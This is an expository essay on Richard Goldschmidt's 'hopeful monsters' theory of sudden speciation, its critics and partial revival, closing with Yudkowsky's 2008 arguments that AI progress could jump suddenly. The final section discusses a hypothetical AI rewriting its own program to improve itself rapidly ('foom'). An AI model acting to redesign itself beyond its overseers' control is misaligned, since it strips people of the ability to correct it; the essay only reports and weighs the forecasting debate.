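# Goldschmidt's Hopeful Monsters and the Debate over Sudden Jumps in AI Progress

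## Goldschmidt's theory that new species arise in single steps

Biologists and AI forecasters have both argued over whether something new in kind can appear in one step or only through many small ones. In biology, the best-known defender of the single step was Richard Goldschmidt (1878–1958), a German-born geneticist. He argued in *The Material Basis of Evolution* (1940) that the slow accumulation of small inherited changes produces local varieties but never a new species. He believed that new species begin with rare individuals so altered that they are monsters compared with their parents. A few of these "hopeful monsters" happen to suit an available way of life. Most biologists rejected the theory, though parts of it have since found defenders.

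In the debate about AI, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A discontinuity is a jump in a measure of progress well above its past trend, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. People who write about either rarely mention Goldschmidt. Some of them argue from human evolution, but the similarities between their debate and his mostly don't come from his influence.

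### Small steps and leaps before 1940

A mutation is a change in an organism's hereditary material that its offspring can inherit. In natural selection, individuals whose inherited traits fit their surroundings leave more offspring, so those traits spread. Gradualism holds that large evolutionary changes consist of many small inherited ones, each preserved by selection. This was Darwin's view, and in the 1930s and 1940s it became part of the "evolutionary synthesis", in which Theodosius Dobzhansky, Ernst Mayr, George Gaylord Simpson and others joined Darwin's theory to genetics.

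Saltation, from the Latin for a leap, is a large evolutionary change in one or very few generations. Saltationism holds that such changes create new species or body plans, an idea that predates Goldschmidt. The French zoologist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire suggested in the early nineteenth century that disturbances of the embryo could transform an animal abruptly. In the 1860s the anatomist Albert von Kölliker argued against Darwin that evolution proceeds by leaps, and around 1900 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries believed he had watched evening primroses produce new species in single mutations. William Bateson's work was the closest to Goldschmidt's later interests. In 1894 Bateson described homeosis, the transformation of one body part into the likeness of another, and took it as evidence that the gaps between species come from gaps in variation. *Homeotic Mutants and the Assimilation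 of Developmental Genetics into the Evolutionary Synthesis* (Dietrich, Davis and Jacobs, 2009) begins its history of the subject with Bateson.

### The gypsy moth and the limits of a species

Goldschmidt trained in embryology and classical anatomy at Heidelberg and Munich before turning to genetics. In 1911 he began breeding the gypsy moth, *Lymantria dispar*, and he worked with it for more than two decades, mostly at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Biology in Berlin. He had to leave Germany in 1935 because he was Jewish, and he took a chair at Berkeley the following year.

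The moth has many geographic races, and Goldschmidt studied how they differ and what the differences do. He concluded that the races were adaptations to local conditions and that selection had shaped them by accumulating small variations. *L'œuvre de Richard Goldschmidt* (Schmitt, 2000) observes that he agreed with the neo-Darwinians up to this point. He disagreed with them about whether such races were becoming new species. Darwin had regarded a well-marked variety as a species in the making, but Goldschmidt held that the races remained variants of one moth however far they diverged, and he saw no series of forms leading from that species to the next.

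This led him to the distinction on which the book rests. Its first part, "Microevolution", deals with change within a species, and its second, "Macroevolution", with the origin of new species and of larger groups such as genera, families and orders. Goldschmidt thought the two processes had different mechanisms and that no amount of time would turn one into the other, whereas gradualists saw macroevolution as microevolution continued for longer. His is a large conclusion to draw from races that had failed to become species, and it leans heavily on a single well-studied insect. But it can be tested by observation, since a gradualist can answer it by finding populations partway between one species and another.

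Goldschmidt's work on the moths' caterpillars mattered more in the end. Their colouring differs from race to race, and he traced large differences in pattern to small differences in the pace of development. He proposed that some genes, which he called rate genes, set the speed of chemical reactions in the growing animal, and he then extended the idea to all genes. A small change in an early rate could have a large effect on the adult.

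### Systemic mutation

Goldschmidt thought small mutations could not turn one species into another, so he proposed two other mechanisms. Readers have confused them ever since, partly because he used the word "macromutation" for both. Dietrich (2000), in *From Hopeful Monsters to Homeotic Effects*, treats them as separate models, one based on the structure of the hereditary material and the other on development.

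The structural mechanism, systemic mutation, depends on an unusual view of the gene. Most geneticists of the time pictured genes as separate particles, strung like beads along a chromosome, a threadlike body in the cell nucleus. Goldschmidt came to think that there were no such particles. His best evidence was the position effect, in which the same piece of chromosome could affect the animal differently depending on what lay next to it. Turning a segment round, or moving it to another chromosome, sometimes altered the organism even though no gene appeared to have changed. He concluded that heredity works through the pattern of the whole chromosome or of large sections of it.

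He explained this mostly through comparisons, which Lamm (2008) collects and analyses in *Hopeful Heretic*. In one, a violin string sounds A when it vibrates along its whole length and C when a finger stops it at a certain point. A mutation that maps to one spot on a chromosome may be like the finger on the string, in which case its location would not prove that a separate working unit exists there.

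Goldschmidt explained systemic mutation by comparing the chromosome to a long printed sentence of several hundred letters. Ordinary small mutations are like occasional misprints, which leave the sense intact, or a wrong word, such as "rose" for "sore", which hardly troubles the reader. A systemic mutation is like setting the same pieces of type into a wholly different sentence with a different meaning. It rearranges the whole chromosome pattern, producing what he called "a new chemical system" and with it a new species. He thought the new pattern affected development as a unit, and that many separate changes could not add up to the same effect. Nearly every rearrangement of several hundred letters is gibberish. In Goldschmidt's analogy, the complexity of the language stands for selection, which eliminates the arrangements that make no sense, but he did not say how often a sensible one would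 turn up.

In Goldschmidt's theory, the organism's form changes in a single step, but its hereditary material may have been changing piece by piece for some time. He wrote that a systemic mutation need not happen all at once. The chromosomes might pass through several rearrangements, which Sewall Wright, an American founder of population genetics who reviewed the book in 1941, described as "subliminal steps" leading up to a threshold. Goldschmidt compared this to rearranging mosaic blocks from one picture into another, where the new picture emerges only once every block is in place.

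Goldschmidt had no direct evidence of a systemic mutation, as Dietrich and colleagues note. He could correctly point out that related species usually differ in the arrangement of their chromosomes, but these differences may have built up after the species separated. He argued for systemic mutations by analogy with his other mechanism, much as Darwin had argued by analogy for natural selection. Lamm thinks Goldschmidt's comparisons to violin strings and typesetters were meant only to show an audience of geneticists that the action of a pattern was at least a coherent idea.

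### Developmental macromutation

The other mechanism, the developmental macromutation, needs no new theory of the gene. It is a mutation that alters a process early in growth and so produces a greatly changed adult, though the change in the hereditary material may be quite small. The idea grew out of the work on rates. Goldschmidt held that for a trait to develop normally, a gene has to produce enough of some substance, fast enough, during a critical period of development. If there is too little, the trait does not appear, and if enough comes at the wrong moment, the trait appears in an abnormal form.

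His favourite cases were homeotic mutants of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, laboratory examples of Bateson's homeosis. In a mutant called *aristapedia*, which the Russian geneticist Elizaveta Balkashina discovered in 1926, leglike structures grow where the antennae should be. An adult fly's antennae and legs develop from small discs of tissue in the larva, and in the mutant the antennal disc divides into segments too early. Goldschmidt reasoned that both kinds of disc can respond to a chemical signal that induces legs, but the antennal disc is normally too immature when that signal arrives and responds to a later one instead. In his account, the mutation makes the antennal disc mature at the same time as the leg discs, so the leg signal acts on it too, and a single change in timing replaces the whole antenna with a segmented leg.

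Werner Braun, a student in Goldschmidt's Berkeley laboratory, tested parts of this. If the mutant antenna was developing as a leg, genes that shorten legs should also shorten it, and genes that normally affect only antennae should not affect it. Braun crossed the flies and confirmed both predictions. He also transplanted discs between larvae. Mutant discs grew into legs inside normal hosts, and normal discs grew into antennae inside mutant hosts, so the mutation seemed to have changed the disc's readiness to respond rather than the signal. Schmitt thinks less of these transplants than Dietrich and colleagues do and calls the technique too imprecise to yield much. Later geneticists abandoned the timing explanation in any case, but the underlying observation that one mutation can redirect the development of an entire body part still holds.

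Goldschmidt then looked for signs that such changes had happened in nature. Flies have one pair of wings, with a pair of small balancing organs behind it where most other winged insects have a second pair of wings. In the mutant *bithorax*, those organs develop partly or wholly as wings, and the result can be a four-winged fly. Goldschmidt suggested that if one mutation could turn balancing organs into wings, one might also have turned the hind wings of flies' four-winged ancestors into balancing organs. He also noticed that another mutant, *tetraltera*, had structures strikingly similar to the stunted wings of *Termitoxenia*, a fly that lives inside termite nests. These wings are normal for *Termitoxenia* and suit its way of life. Such resemblances show that a mutation can produce a form that also evolved in nature, but they cannot show that the form evolved in the same way.

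Historians disagree about how the two mechanisms fit together. Schmitt, following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, finds a contradiction. Goldschmidt spends the middle of the book dismissing the gene, then near the end relies on mutations of single genes to make his monsters. Lamm finds the book more consistent. Goldschmidt said explicitly that his account of macroevolution required only single genetic changes that affect the whole developing organism at once, whatever their physical nature. He also believed that all such changes were systemic mutations, and he used the fly mutants to show that an embryo could survive a large jump. The idea of hopeful monsters does not depend on the chromosome theory, and it came first. Goldschmidt first argued for it in a 1933 article in *Science* which, Lamm points out, does not discuss chromosome patterns at all.

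### What makes a monster hopeful

Goldschmidt illustrated the idea with tails, in a passage of the book that Schmitt quotes. The Manx cat has a mutation that fuses the vertebrae of its tail. Mice and rats sometimes have the same deformity, and in all of these animals it produces only a monster. *Archaeopteryx*, the early bird of the Jurassic, had a long bony tail like a lizard's, with feathers along both sides. The same mutation there would have spread the feathers into a fan, which is far better for flight, making the animal a hopeful monster.

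The anatomical change is the same in the cat and the bird, so a monster's hope depends on more than the mutation. The altered body must also suit a way of life within its reach, which an ecologist would call an unoccupied niche. Selection still has a role in Goldschmidt's theory, since it eliminates nearly all monsters, but it does not build the new form bit by bit.

A hopeful monster also has to be a working animal, and Goldschmidt drew on his training as an embryologist to explain how it could be. When one part of a growing embryo changes, the parts around it adjust as they develop. A mutation that acts early enough can therefore produce a strange body whose organs are still properly arranged in relation to one another. Schmitt considers this the most fruitful idea in the theory. The *Archaeopteryx* story is only an illustration. Nobody has seen the mutant, and Goldschmidt inferred it from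 the difference between an ancient tail and a modern one.

### The problem he thought gradualists had not solved

Selection can preserve a small change only if the change is useful, or at least harmless, when it first appears. A slightly longer beak or darker wing can easily meet this condition, but it is much harder to see how the early stages of an organ could meet it if the organ seems to work only when complete. The English zoologist St George Mivart raised this objection against Darwin in 1871, and Goldschmidt repeated it at the start of his book. He challenged gradualists to explain how the selection of small mutations could produce a long list of features, including hair, feathers, the segmented bodies of arthropods and vertebrates, compound eyes and the poison apparatus of snakes. He thought they had shown how selection adjusts existing structures but had only assumed that the same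 process could create new ones.

The need for coordination made the problem worse. A new limb or a rearranged head needs matching muscles, nerves and blood vessels, and if each of these depends on its own small mutations, a great many mutations have to arise and spread together. Goldschmidt answered that the embryo already makes most of these adjustments as it develops. In 1952 he wrote that the regulating processes of development remove much of the need to collect "more and more modifiers for a thousand details". On his account, one change at the right point in growth sets off the rest. This is the hardest part of the theory to dismiss, because it rests on what embryologists had observed in embryos and doesn't depend on systemic mutation, for which evidence is missing.

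Goldschmidt also argued that his theory was simpler. In a 1945 paper on *podoptera*, a mutant whose wings partly turn into leg-like structures, he explained the origin of insect wings by one reversible switch and contrasted this with the long story a Darwinian would have to invent. The example was a poor choice because it required wings and legs to be versions of the same organ, which few zoologists believed even then.

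Some support came from people who did not share his conclusion. In 1933 Dobzhansky, who became one of the leading gradualists, and the geneticist Calvin Bridges studied a homeotic mutant fly whose mouthparts grew as segmented appendages. They concluded that a single mutation could alter the "fundamental" structures taxonomists use to tell whole families and orders apart, which many biologists had thought impossible. Goldschmidt accepted this, but he spent much of his remaining career contesting their further claim that such a mutant was obviously not a new species.

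## Why most biologists rejected the theory, and what has been revived

The main argument against large mutations was published ten years before Goldschmidt's book. In 1930 Ronald Fisher, an English statistician and a founder of population genetics, used a page of geometry to argue that adaptation proceeds by very small steps. Biologists often cited the argument but seldom worked with it until the 1990s, according to *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon 2014).

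### Fisher's geometric argument

Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each independent trait. The organism lies at a distance z from the optimum, the best combination of traits for its surroundings. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. The mutation is beneficial if the organism ends up nearer the optimum, which means inside a sphere of radius z centred on the optimum.

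A tiny step has almost an even chance of landing inside, because at that scale the surface is nearly flat and half of all directions lead inward. A longer step can start in roughly the right direction and still end outside, because the surface curves. A step longer than the sphere's diameter, 2z, always lands outside.

Adding traits makes large steps much riskier. If θ is the angle between the mutation and the direct line to the optimum, the square of the new distance is z² − 2zr cos θ + r², so the mutation helps only when cos θ is greater than r/2z. But in a space of many dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given line, and cos θ is usually close to zero. With n traits, √n cos θ approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In simulations that *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity*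 (2021) reports, the match is very good from about ten traits upward. The chance that a mutation is beneficial is therefore about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of the bell curve that lies below a given value.

For an organism with 25 traits at distance 1 from its optimum, a mutation of size 0.1 has a 0.40 chance of being beneficial, and one of size 0.5 has a 0.11 chance. A mutation of size 1, equal to the whole distance to the optimum, has a 0.006 chance, or about one in 160. With 100 traits, a mutation of size 0.5 has that same 0.006 chance.

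Goldschmidt could have disputed two of Fisher's assumptions. Fisher's mutations push every trait in a random direction, whereas Goldschmidt held that an embryo adjusts the neighbouring parts when one part changes, which would make useful combinations less rare. Fisher's model also has a single optimum, whereas a hopeful monster takes up a new way of life with its own optimum. Large mutations are more likely to help an organism that is far from its optimum. At a distance of 5, a mutation of size 1 helps about 31 per cent of the time. Tenaillon cites an experiment on viruses that infect bacteria, in which as many as 20 per cent of mutations were beneficial in very unfit strains, while the researchers detected no beneficial mutations in fit ones. This helps Goldschmidt's case only modestly, because an animal so badly suited to its surroundings still has to survive long enough to breed.

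### Kimura's correction

Fisher had left out luck. A new mutation starts in one individual, which may by chance die or fail to pass it on, even if the mutation is beneficial. If carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as other individuals, and s is small, the mutation has a probability of only about 2s of spreading through the whole population. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100. In 1983 the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that medium-sized mutations therefore contribute most to adaptation, because small ones usually disappear even when they are beneficial, and large ones, though more likely to survive if beneficial, seldom are.

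The American geneticist H. Allen Orr later calculated how fast a population approaches its optimum under both effects. *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* shows that progress is fastest when r√n/2z is about 0.95, which for the organism with 25 traits means a mutation of size 0.38. The table applies Orr's formula to that organism.

| Size of mutation (r) | Chance that it is beneficial | Average progress per mutation, relative to the best size |
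|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.38 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

The last column compares individual mutations. Small mutations almost certainly arise more often than large ones, so their total share of evolution is larger than the column suggests.

A population usually needs many mutations to reach its optimum. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, simulated this whole process for organisms with 25 traits. In one set of runs, the average new mutation was a tenth as large as the starting distance to the optimum. The sizes of the more than 12,000 mutations that spread followed a nearly exponential distribution, with many small ones and a few large ones. Orr's earlier work had found that the largest mutation to spread was on average far bigger than Fisher's argument implied. Fisher was therefore wrong to conclude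 that only tiny changes matter, but Orr's results don't support hopeful monsters, because his large mutations move an organism only part of the way to an optimum it was already approaching, and ordinary selection takes it the remaining distance.

### Mates, chromosomes and genes

A hopeful monster is the only one of its kind, so in most animals it has to mate with a normal individual. If its chromosomes are too different for that, it leaves no descendants. If it can breed, its offspring may be intermediate between the two parents and poorly suited to either one's way of life. Even *Evidence of Repeated and Independent Saltational Evolution in a Peculiar Genus*, which argues for saltation in a group of sphinx moths, accepts that selection will act strongly against most such mutants and mentions only a very few suspected cases in wild plants and insects.

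Simpson made a related complaint in 1944, which Dietrich and colleagues quote: "the appearance of a mutant individual is not evolution". The mutation still has to spread. Wright had objected in his 1941 review that Goldschmidt gave no serious thought to how it would spread, and Goldschmidt eventually accepted the criticism. The two men worked on the problem together, though they never published jointly. By 1950 Wright had incorporated large mutations into his own theory, in which a species consists of many small, partly separate groups. Chance can make a variant common in one group even when selection across the whole species would have removed it. Goldschmidt gladly accepted this account and afterwards gave natural selection and population structure a larger role in the success of his monsters.

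Another difficulty for systemic mutation was that drastic chromosome rearrangements often produce no visible change. If the chromosome pattern makes the species, they should produce drastically different organisms. Roughly one person in 500 carries a balanced translocation, in which two chromosomes have exchanged pieces, and most carriers are healthy. The Indian muntjac, a small deer, has six chromosomes in the female and seven in the male, while its close relative the Chinese muntjac has 46, yet the two look much alike.

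Biologists also rejected Goldschmidt's view that the gene is not a distinct unit. From the 1950s, molecular biologists identified genes as particular stretches of DNA, most of which carry instructions for making a protein. Position effects turned out to be real, since nearby DNA can make a gene more or less active, but they gave no reason to abandon the gene as a unit. Goldschmidt's rejection of the gene, along with his theories about evolution, seriously harmed his reputation (Dietrich, 2003, *Richard Goldschmidt*).

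Dietrich criticizes both mechanisms in a passage quoted in *Hopeful Monsters*, a page by the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution. Dietrich writes that systemic mutation relied too heavily on a model of genetic structure that nobody could confirm, and that the developmental version relied too heavily on the embryo's ability to turn a major genetic change into a working new species. Dietrich still values the work as one of the first serious attempts to bring genetics, development and evolution together, whether or not Goldschmidt was right.

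### Gould's defence and the half-turned flatfish

Gould tried to save part of the theory in a 1977 essay, "The Return of Hopeful Monsters". He kept the developmental mechanism but rejected systemic mutation and Goldschmidt's belief that abrupt change discredits Darwinism. In the passages that NCSE quotes, Gould supposes that a hopeful monster can still breed with the rest of its species, so a favourable form spreads by ordinary selection. This form serves as a "key" adaptation that moves its owners into a different way of life, and many smaller changes then refine it.

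This deals with the problem of the missing mate fairly well, but it gives up most of what made Goldschmidt's theory distinctive, because selection spreads the mutation and gradual change completes the new form. When Yale University Press reissued Goldschmidt's book in 1982 with an introduction by Gould, the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth reviewed it under the title *Hopeful Monsters Cannot Fly*. The same year, Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin argued at length that ordinary population genetics could explain the patterns in the fossil record that Gould thought it could not explain.

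Gould also appealed to structures that seem to have no possible halfway stage. Some snakes from islands near Mauritius have an upper jawbone in two hinged halves, and he asked how a jaw could be half broken. Critics of gradualism had been asking similar questions about flatfish for a century. A young flounder has an eye on each side of its head. As it grows, one eye moves over the top of the skull, and the adult lies on the seabed with both eyes facing up. Mivart had asked what use an eye would be when it had moved only a little. Goldschmidt counted the flatfish among his hopeful monsters, proposing that a mutation had twisted the skull of a thin-bodied fish already living near the bottom.

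In 2008 the palaeontologist Matt Friedman described two fossil flatfish from about 50 million years ago, *Amphistium* and *Heteronectes*. Each had one eye in the normal place and the other partway towards the top of the head. These fish were past the stage of growth at which the eye moves, so they had lived as adults with the arrangement that Mivart thought useless. The fossils are strong evidence against a single jump from a symmetrical head to a modern flounder's, though we can't tell from them how many mutations were involved, and some of the steps may have been sizeable.

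Goldschmidt had already faced similar evidence in an argument about flies. His former student Claude Villee had claimed that insects with mouthparts intermediate between the biting and sucking types could not feed. Gordon Ferris, an entomologist at Stanford, replied in 1943 that probably hundreds of living fly species had such mouthparts and got along very well. According to Dietrich and colleagues, Goldschmidt answered that these were later variations and that the decisive first step had still been a single mutation. A saltationist could give the same answer about the flatfish, but if every intermediate is treated as a later variation, no intermediate can be evidence against the theory.

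### What single genes can do

Research on homeotic genes has done the most to revive interest in Goldschmidt. The American geneticist Ed Lewis spent decades working out how these genes give each segment of a fly its identity. In 1984 two research groups found that the genes share a stretch of DNA, the homeobox, whose product attaches to other DNA and helps switch genes on and off. Related genes also help lay out the bodies of vertebrates. Goldschmidt was therefore right that a few genes acting early in development strongly influence an animal's form.

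Evolution need not have made new animals out of mutants like the ones in his laboratory. His idea about the origin of flies' balancing organs is an example. The gene that fails in the four-winged mutants, *Ultrabithorax*, is normally active in those organs. But in 1994 Sean Carroll and colleagues found that it is also active in the hind wings of butterflies, which have four full wings. The ancestors of flies therefore probably had it switched on in their hind wings already. Other genes then changed how they responded to it. Later work in flies showed that it acts separately on several of the genes that shape a wing, so the balancing organs more likely evolved in many small steps than in one large one. The four-winged mutants survive in the laboratory but are clearly less fit than normal flies.

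The axolotl, a Mexican salamander that breeds without leaving its gilled larval form, is a better candidate, and Gould used it as an example. *Microarray analysis of a salamander hopeful monster reveals transcriptional signatures* also uses Goldschmidt's phrase for it. The axolotl had an advantage over most hopeful monsters because a salamander larva can already survive on its own.

Marine three-spined sticklebacks have a pelvis with a pair of defensive spines, but several freshwater populations have lost both. David Kingsley and colleagues crossed fish with and without a pelvis and traced the difference to one chromosome region with a large effect and four with smaller effects. By 2010 they had found that fish without a pelvis lack a piece of DNA that switches on a gene called *Pitx1* in that part of the body. When they inserted a working version into fish from such a population, the fish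 grew pelvic structures. The deletion does not stop *Pitx1* from working elsewhere in the body, which may explain why such a large change does not cripple the fish. However, the deletion removes an existing organ and does not explain how that organ arose.

Orr also cites maize and monkeyflowers. The differences between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte, come from as few as five chromosome regions, and a single gene seems to control how the plant branches. The same pattern appears in wild species, where unusually strong selection by farmers can't explain it. In a study of about 500 monkeyflower plants, a few genes of large effect, probably along with many of small effect, accounted for much of the difference between the flowers of two wild species. This is close to what Orr's simulations predict.

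### New plant species by chromosome doubling

Plants sometimes form new species in a single step. When two plant species cross, the hybrid receives one set of chromosomes from each. The two sets often fail to pair properly when the hybrid makes pollen and eggs, which leaves it sterile. If its chromosomes then double, each has an exact partner and the plant becomes fertile. Crosses with either parent species produce offspring with three sets, and these are mostly sterile, so the new plant is reproductively separate from its parents almost at once. It can often fertilise itself or spread by runners, so it doesn't need to find a mate.

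Biologists knew before Goldschmidt wrote that chromosome doubling could produce new plant species. The frontispiece of Haldane's *The Causes of Evolution* (1932) shows *Primula kewensis*, a sterile hybrid primrose, beside the fertile form that chromosome doubling produced, and Haldane asks in the caption whether the fertile form is a new species. In 2009 Troy Wood and colleagues estimated that an increase in the number of chromosome sets accompanies 15 per cent of speciation events in flowering plants and 31 per cent in ferns.

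This is literally saltation, and gradualists accept it. It supports Goldschmidt less than it may seem to, because doubling copies the existing chromosomes without rearranging them into a new pattern. The resulting plant usually resembles its parents or falls between them.

### Bursts in the fossil record

People often confuse Goldschmidt's theory with punctuated equilibrium, which Gould and Niles Eldredge proposed in 1972. They held that most species change little for millions of years and that most change happens in short bursts when new species form. The bursts are short only by geological standards. A species that takes 50,000 years to form and then lasts five million has spent 1 per cent of its history forming, and those 50,000 years may fit into a thin layer of rock. For an insect that breeds once a year, they are still 50,000 generations, which is ample time for selection to work through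 small steps. Gould encouraged the confusion. *Richard Goldschmidt's Heresies* describes how Gould adopted the label "Goldschmidtian" in the 1980s to advertise the novelty of his theory.

*Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life* (Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2025), published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, has since reported new evidence for bursts. It uses a statistical model of evolutionary trees, in which each fork is one lineage splitting into two. Standard methods assume that change builds up along the branches over time. The new model adds a "spike" of change at each fork and allows for hidden forks, whose other branch died out or left no data. The researchers tested whether each dataset supported including these spikes. On simulated data with 500 characters per lineage, the method identified the correct model in 150 of 200 trials and was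 undecided in the other 50.

They applied it to 14 real datasets. Of 11 standard sets of DNA sequences, five favoured the spikes, three rejected them and the rest were inconclusive. Three larger case studies favoured them overwhelmingly:

| Dataset | Share of change at the forks |
|---|---|
| Body features of squid, octopuses and their relatives | 99% |
| A family of ancient enzymes | 27% |
| Vocabulary of Indo-European languages | 24% |

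The first figure comes from 153 features in 27 living species and 52 fossils. On average, about seven features changed at each fork, while fewer than two would have changed gradually in 500 million years. Douglas and colleagues suggest that bursts of adaptation to new habitats caused these changes. They add that some of the features depend on one another and may have changed together, which would make the bursts look sharper than they were.

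Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Octopus, squid study yields new evidence on evolution* presents the paper as confirming that rapid change almost always coincides with branching. That is too strong, because three of the 11 DNA datasets went against the method. The Smithsonian palaeontologist Gene Hunt told Quanta Magazine in *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees* (2025) that there are probably hundreds more fossil datasets to try.

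The researchers call the pattern "saltative branching", but they note that "instantaneous" depends on the timescale, and each spike could represent thousands of generations. In the same Quanta Magazine article, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel gives a gradualist explanation of the bursts, attributing them to very rapid adaptation by natural selection.

### What biologists now accept

Most biologists now accept that chromosome doubling can produce a new plant species in a generation or two, and that a single mutation can remove, repeat or reshape a whole body part. They also accept that crosses between species can produce sudden novelty, since some hybrids have traits more extreme than those of either parent. *Transgressive Hybrids as Hopeful Monsters* applies Goldschmidt's phrase to these hybrids but argues that ordinary population genetics can explain how they succeed.

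Cells can also undergo something like the chromosome upheavals Goldschmidt proposed, shattering and rebuilding parts of their chromosomes in a single event. Researchers first noticed this in cancers. *Chromoanagenesis* cites reports that organisms can survive such rearrangements and pass them to offspring, and it connects the rearrangements to Goldschmidt's ideas. This makes sudden repatterning more believable than it was in 1940, but nobody has observed it producing a new kind of organism.

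No one has documented a single mutation that built a complex new organ or body plan. In *Hopeless Monsters*, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne calls the idea that this happens wrong but resilient, and says its supporters try to explain features such as the jaws of vertebrates and the feathers of early birds. A minority still argues that homeotic mutants founded some lineages. One of their living examples is a form of shepherd's purse that grows stamens in place of petals and persists in the wild. It can fertilise itself, so it doesn't need a similar mate. Botanists still classify it as shepherd's purse.

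## The argument from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI

People who expect AI to improve suddenly often cite the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines separated only a few million years ago and still share most of their DNA, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If a modest change to an ape's brain had such consequences, a modest change to an AI might too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, made this argument in 2008 during a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means a very fast, local takeoff in which one AI system improves itself far beyond all others.

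### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky first put the argument as a dialogue, *Surprised by Brains* (2008), between two observers who have watched the universe since its beginning without ever seeing intelligence. One, Believer, predicts that brains with language will design complex machines within centuries. The other, Skeptic, replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years and have done nothing of the sort. Skeptic also doubts that chimpanzees would fall behind the human line, since they share 95 per cent of its genome and so should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas.

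Believer can only guess at what set humans apart from chimpanzees. Learning might compound over a long childhood. A slightly better capacity for abstraction might make the search for ideas much faster, or a brain might become able to control itself. Thinking might have a critical threshold, so that a single missing component makes a large difference in ability. Or the human line might have begun a series of changes that chimpanzees never started. Believer adds that all of these may be true and may multiply one another's effects.

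The reader knows Skeptic is wrong, which makes the dialogue persuasive but limits what it can prove. When a commenter asked how the dialogue was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied that it was one, and that the debate would already be over if it proved anything. He wanted readers to notice how absurd human intelligence would have sounded beforehand.

Yudkowsky went a little further in *Hard Takeoff*, on 2 December 2008, writing that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, a point at which a few final adjustments turn a passable mind into an extraordinary one. The suggestion was only light, he explained, because a few million years is long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap could be the sum of many changes. As evidence for a threshold, he thought that the overall anatomy of the two brains had not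 diverged much, and that human artefacts had become far more sophisticated quite suddenly, a few tens of thousands of years ago. Many archaeologists now doubt that this change in artefacts was so abrupt, because older African sites have yielded beads, pigments and finely made tools. Yudkowsky also allowed that the crucial change might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case he would not expect a matching jump in AI.

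The genetic figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five per cent of a genome of about three billion letters is 150 million letters. Most of those differences probably do nothing, but a great many could still matter. The number of changed letters is also a poor measure of how much an animal has changed. For example, some sticklebacks lost their pelvis through one small deletion.

### A steady climb with a sudden result

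In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008), Yudkowsky guessed at how the human line pulled ahead. In his account, apes that modelled other apes' minds became better at modelling their own. This let them nest one thought inside another, which made language possible, and language led to politics. Apes that could outwit their rivals then did better, and eventually mates came to prefer the witty. He did not insist on the details or the order, only that each improvement made the next more likely, so natural selection could work at a constant rate and still produce what looks from a distance like a leap. "We fell up the stairs," he wrote, and he admitted that he was reasoning from a single case.

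His other illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of further splits each one causes is called k. After n rounds the reaction has changed by a factor of kⁿ, so it grows if k is above 1 and shrinks if k is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006 with its 57th layer. Over 10,000 rounds, a reaction with that k grows about 400-fold, while one with a k of 0.9994, only about 0.12 per cent lower, shrinks to about a 400th of its original size.

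None of these three essays mentions saltation or Goldschmidt. Yudkowsky's account differs from Goldschmidt's on the point that matters most to a biologist, because Yudkowsky describes many changes, each of which selection could favour when it arose. By his figures, brains in the human line grew about fivefold over some five million years. The jump is in what the animals can do with their brains. *Hard Takeoff* explains why evolution cannot supply a missing last gear. Someone who removes a gear from a finished machine can put it back and see the machine start, but evolution never builds the rest of a machine around a part that does not yet exist. Darwin's followers have always said much the same. Goldschmidt's systemic mutation could also involve hidden preparatory steps, but in his theory those steps did not produce the new form until the whole pattern was in place.

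Writing about AI rarely refers to saltation explicitly, and then only briefly. A December 2021 forum post cataloguing evolutionary analogies for AI takeoff lists the theory of saltation beside its entry on thresholds. A footnote defines saltation as radical mutational change, in contrast to gradualism, but the post does not argue that human intelligence arose this way. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, imagined something closer to a hopeful monster, a single, extraordinarily lucky mutation that changed 50 things at once, all of them necessary for culture. The commenter did not believe this had happened and assumed that Ngo did not either. Neither the 2021 post nor the comment mentions Goldschmidt.

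### The separate argument from self-improvement

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting foom is that an AI could improve itself, an argument that does not depend on the comparison with apes. Natural selection improved brains, and brains improved technology, but until now technology has not redesigned the brains that made it. An AI able to rewrite its own program would be improving the intelligence that makes the improvements. He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Steady effort from outside gives steady growth, y = mt, where y is ability, t is time and m is a constant. If ability itself drives the improvement, then dy/dt = my, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky expected a real system either to run out of improvements quickly or to improve very fast. He thought a pace that people could comfortably follow would require an improbably exact law of diminishing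 returns.

One commenter objected that m can take any value and that the equation does not distinguish fast from slow. This is correct, and Yudkowsky did not estimate m. He thought that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff and made only qualitative predictions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that the growth assumptions behind such arguments lack adequate support.

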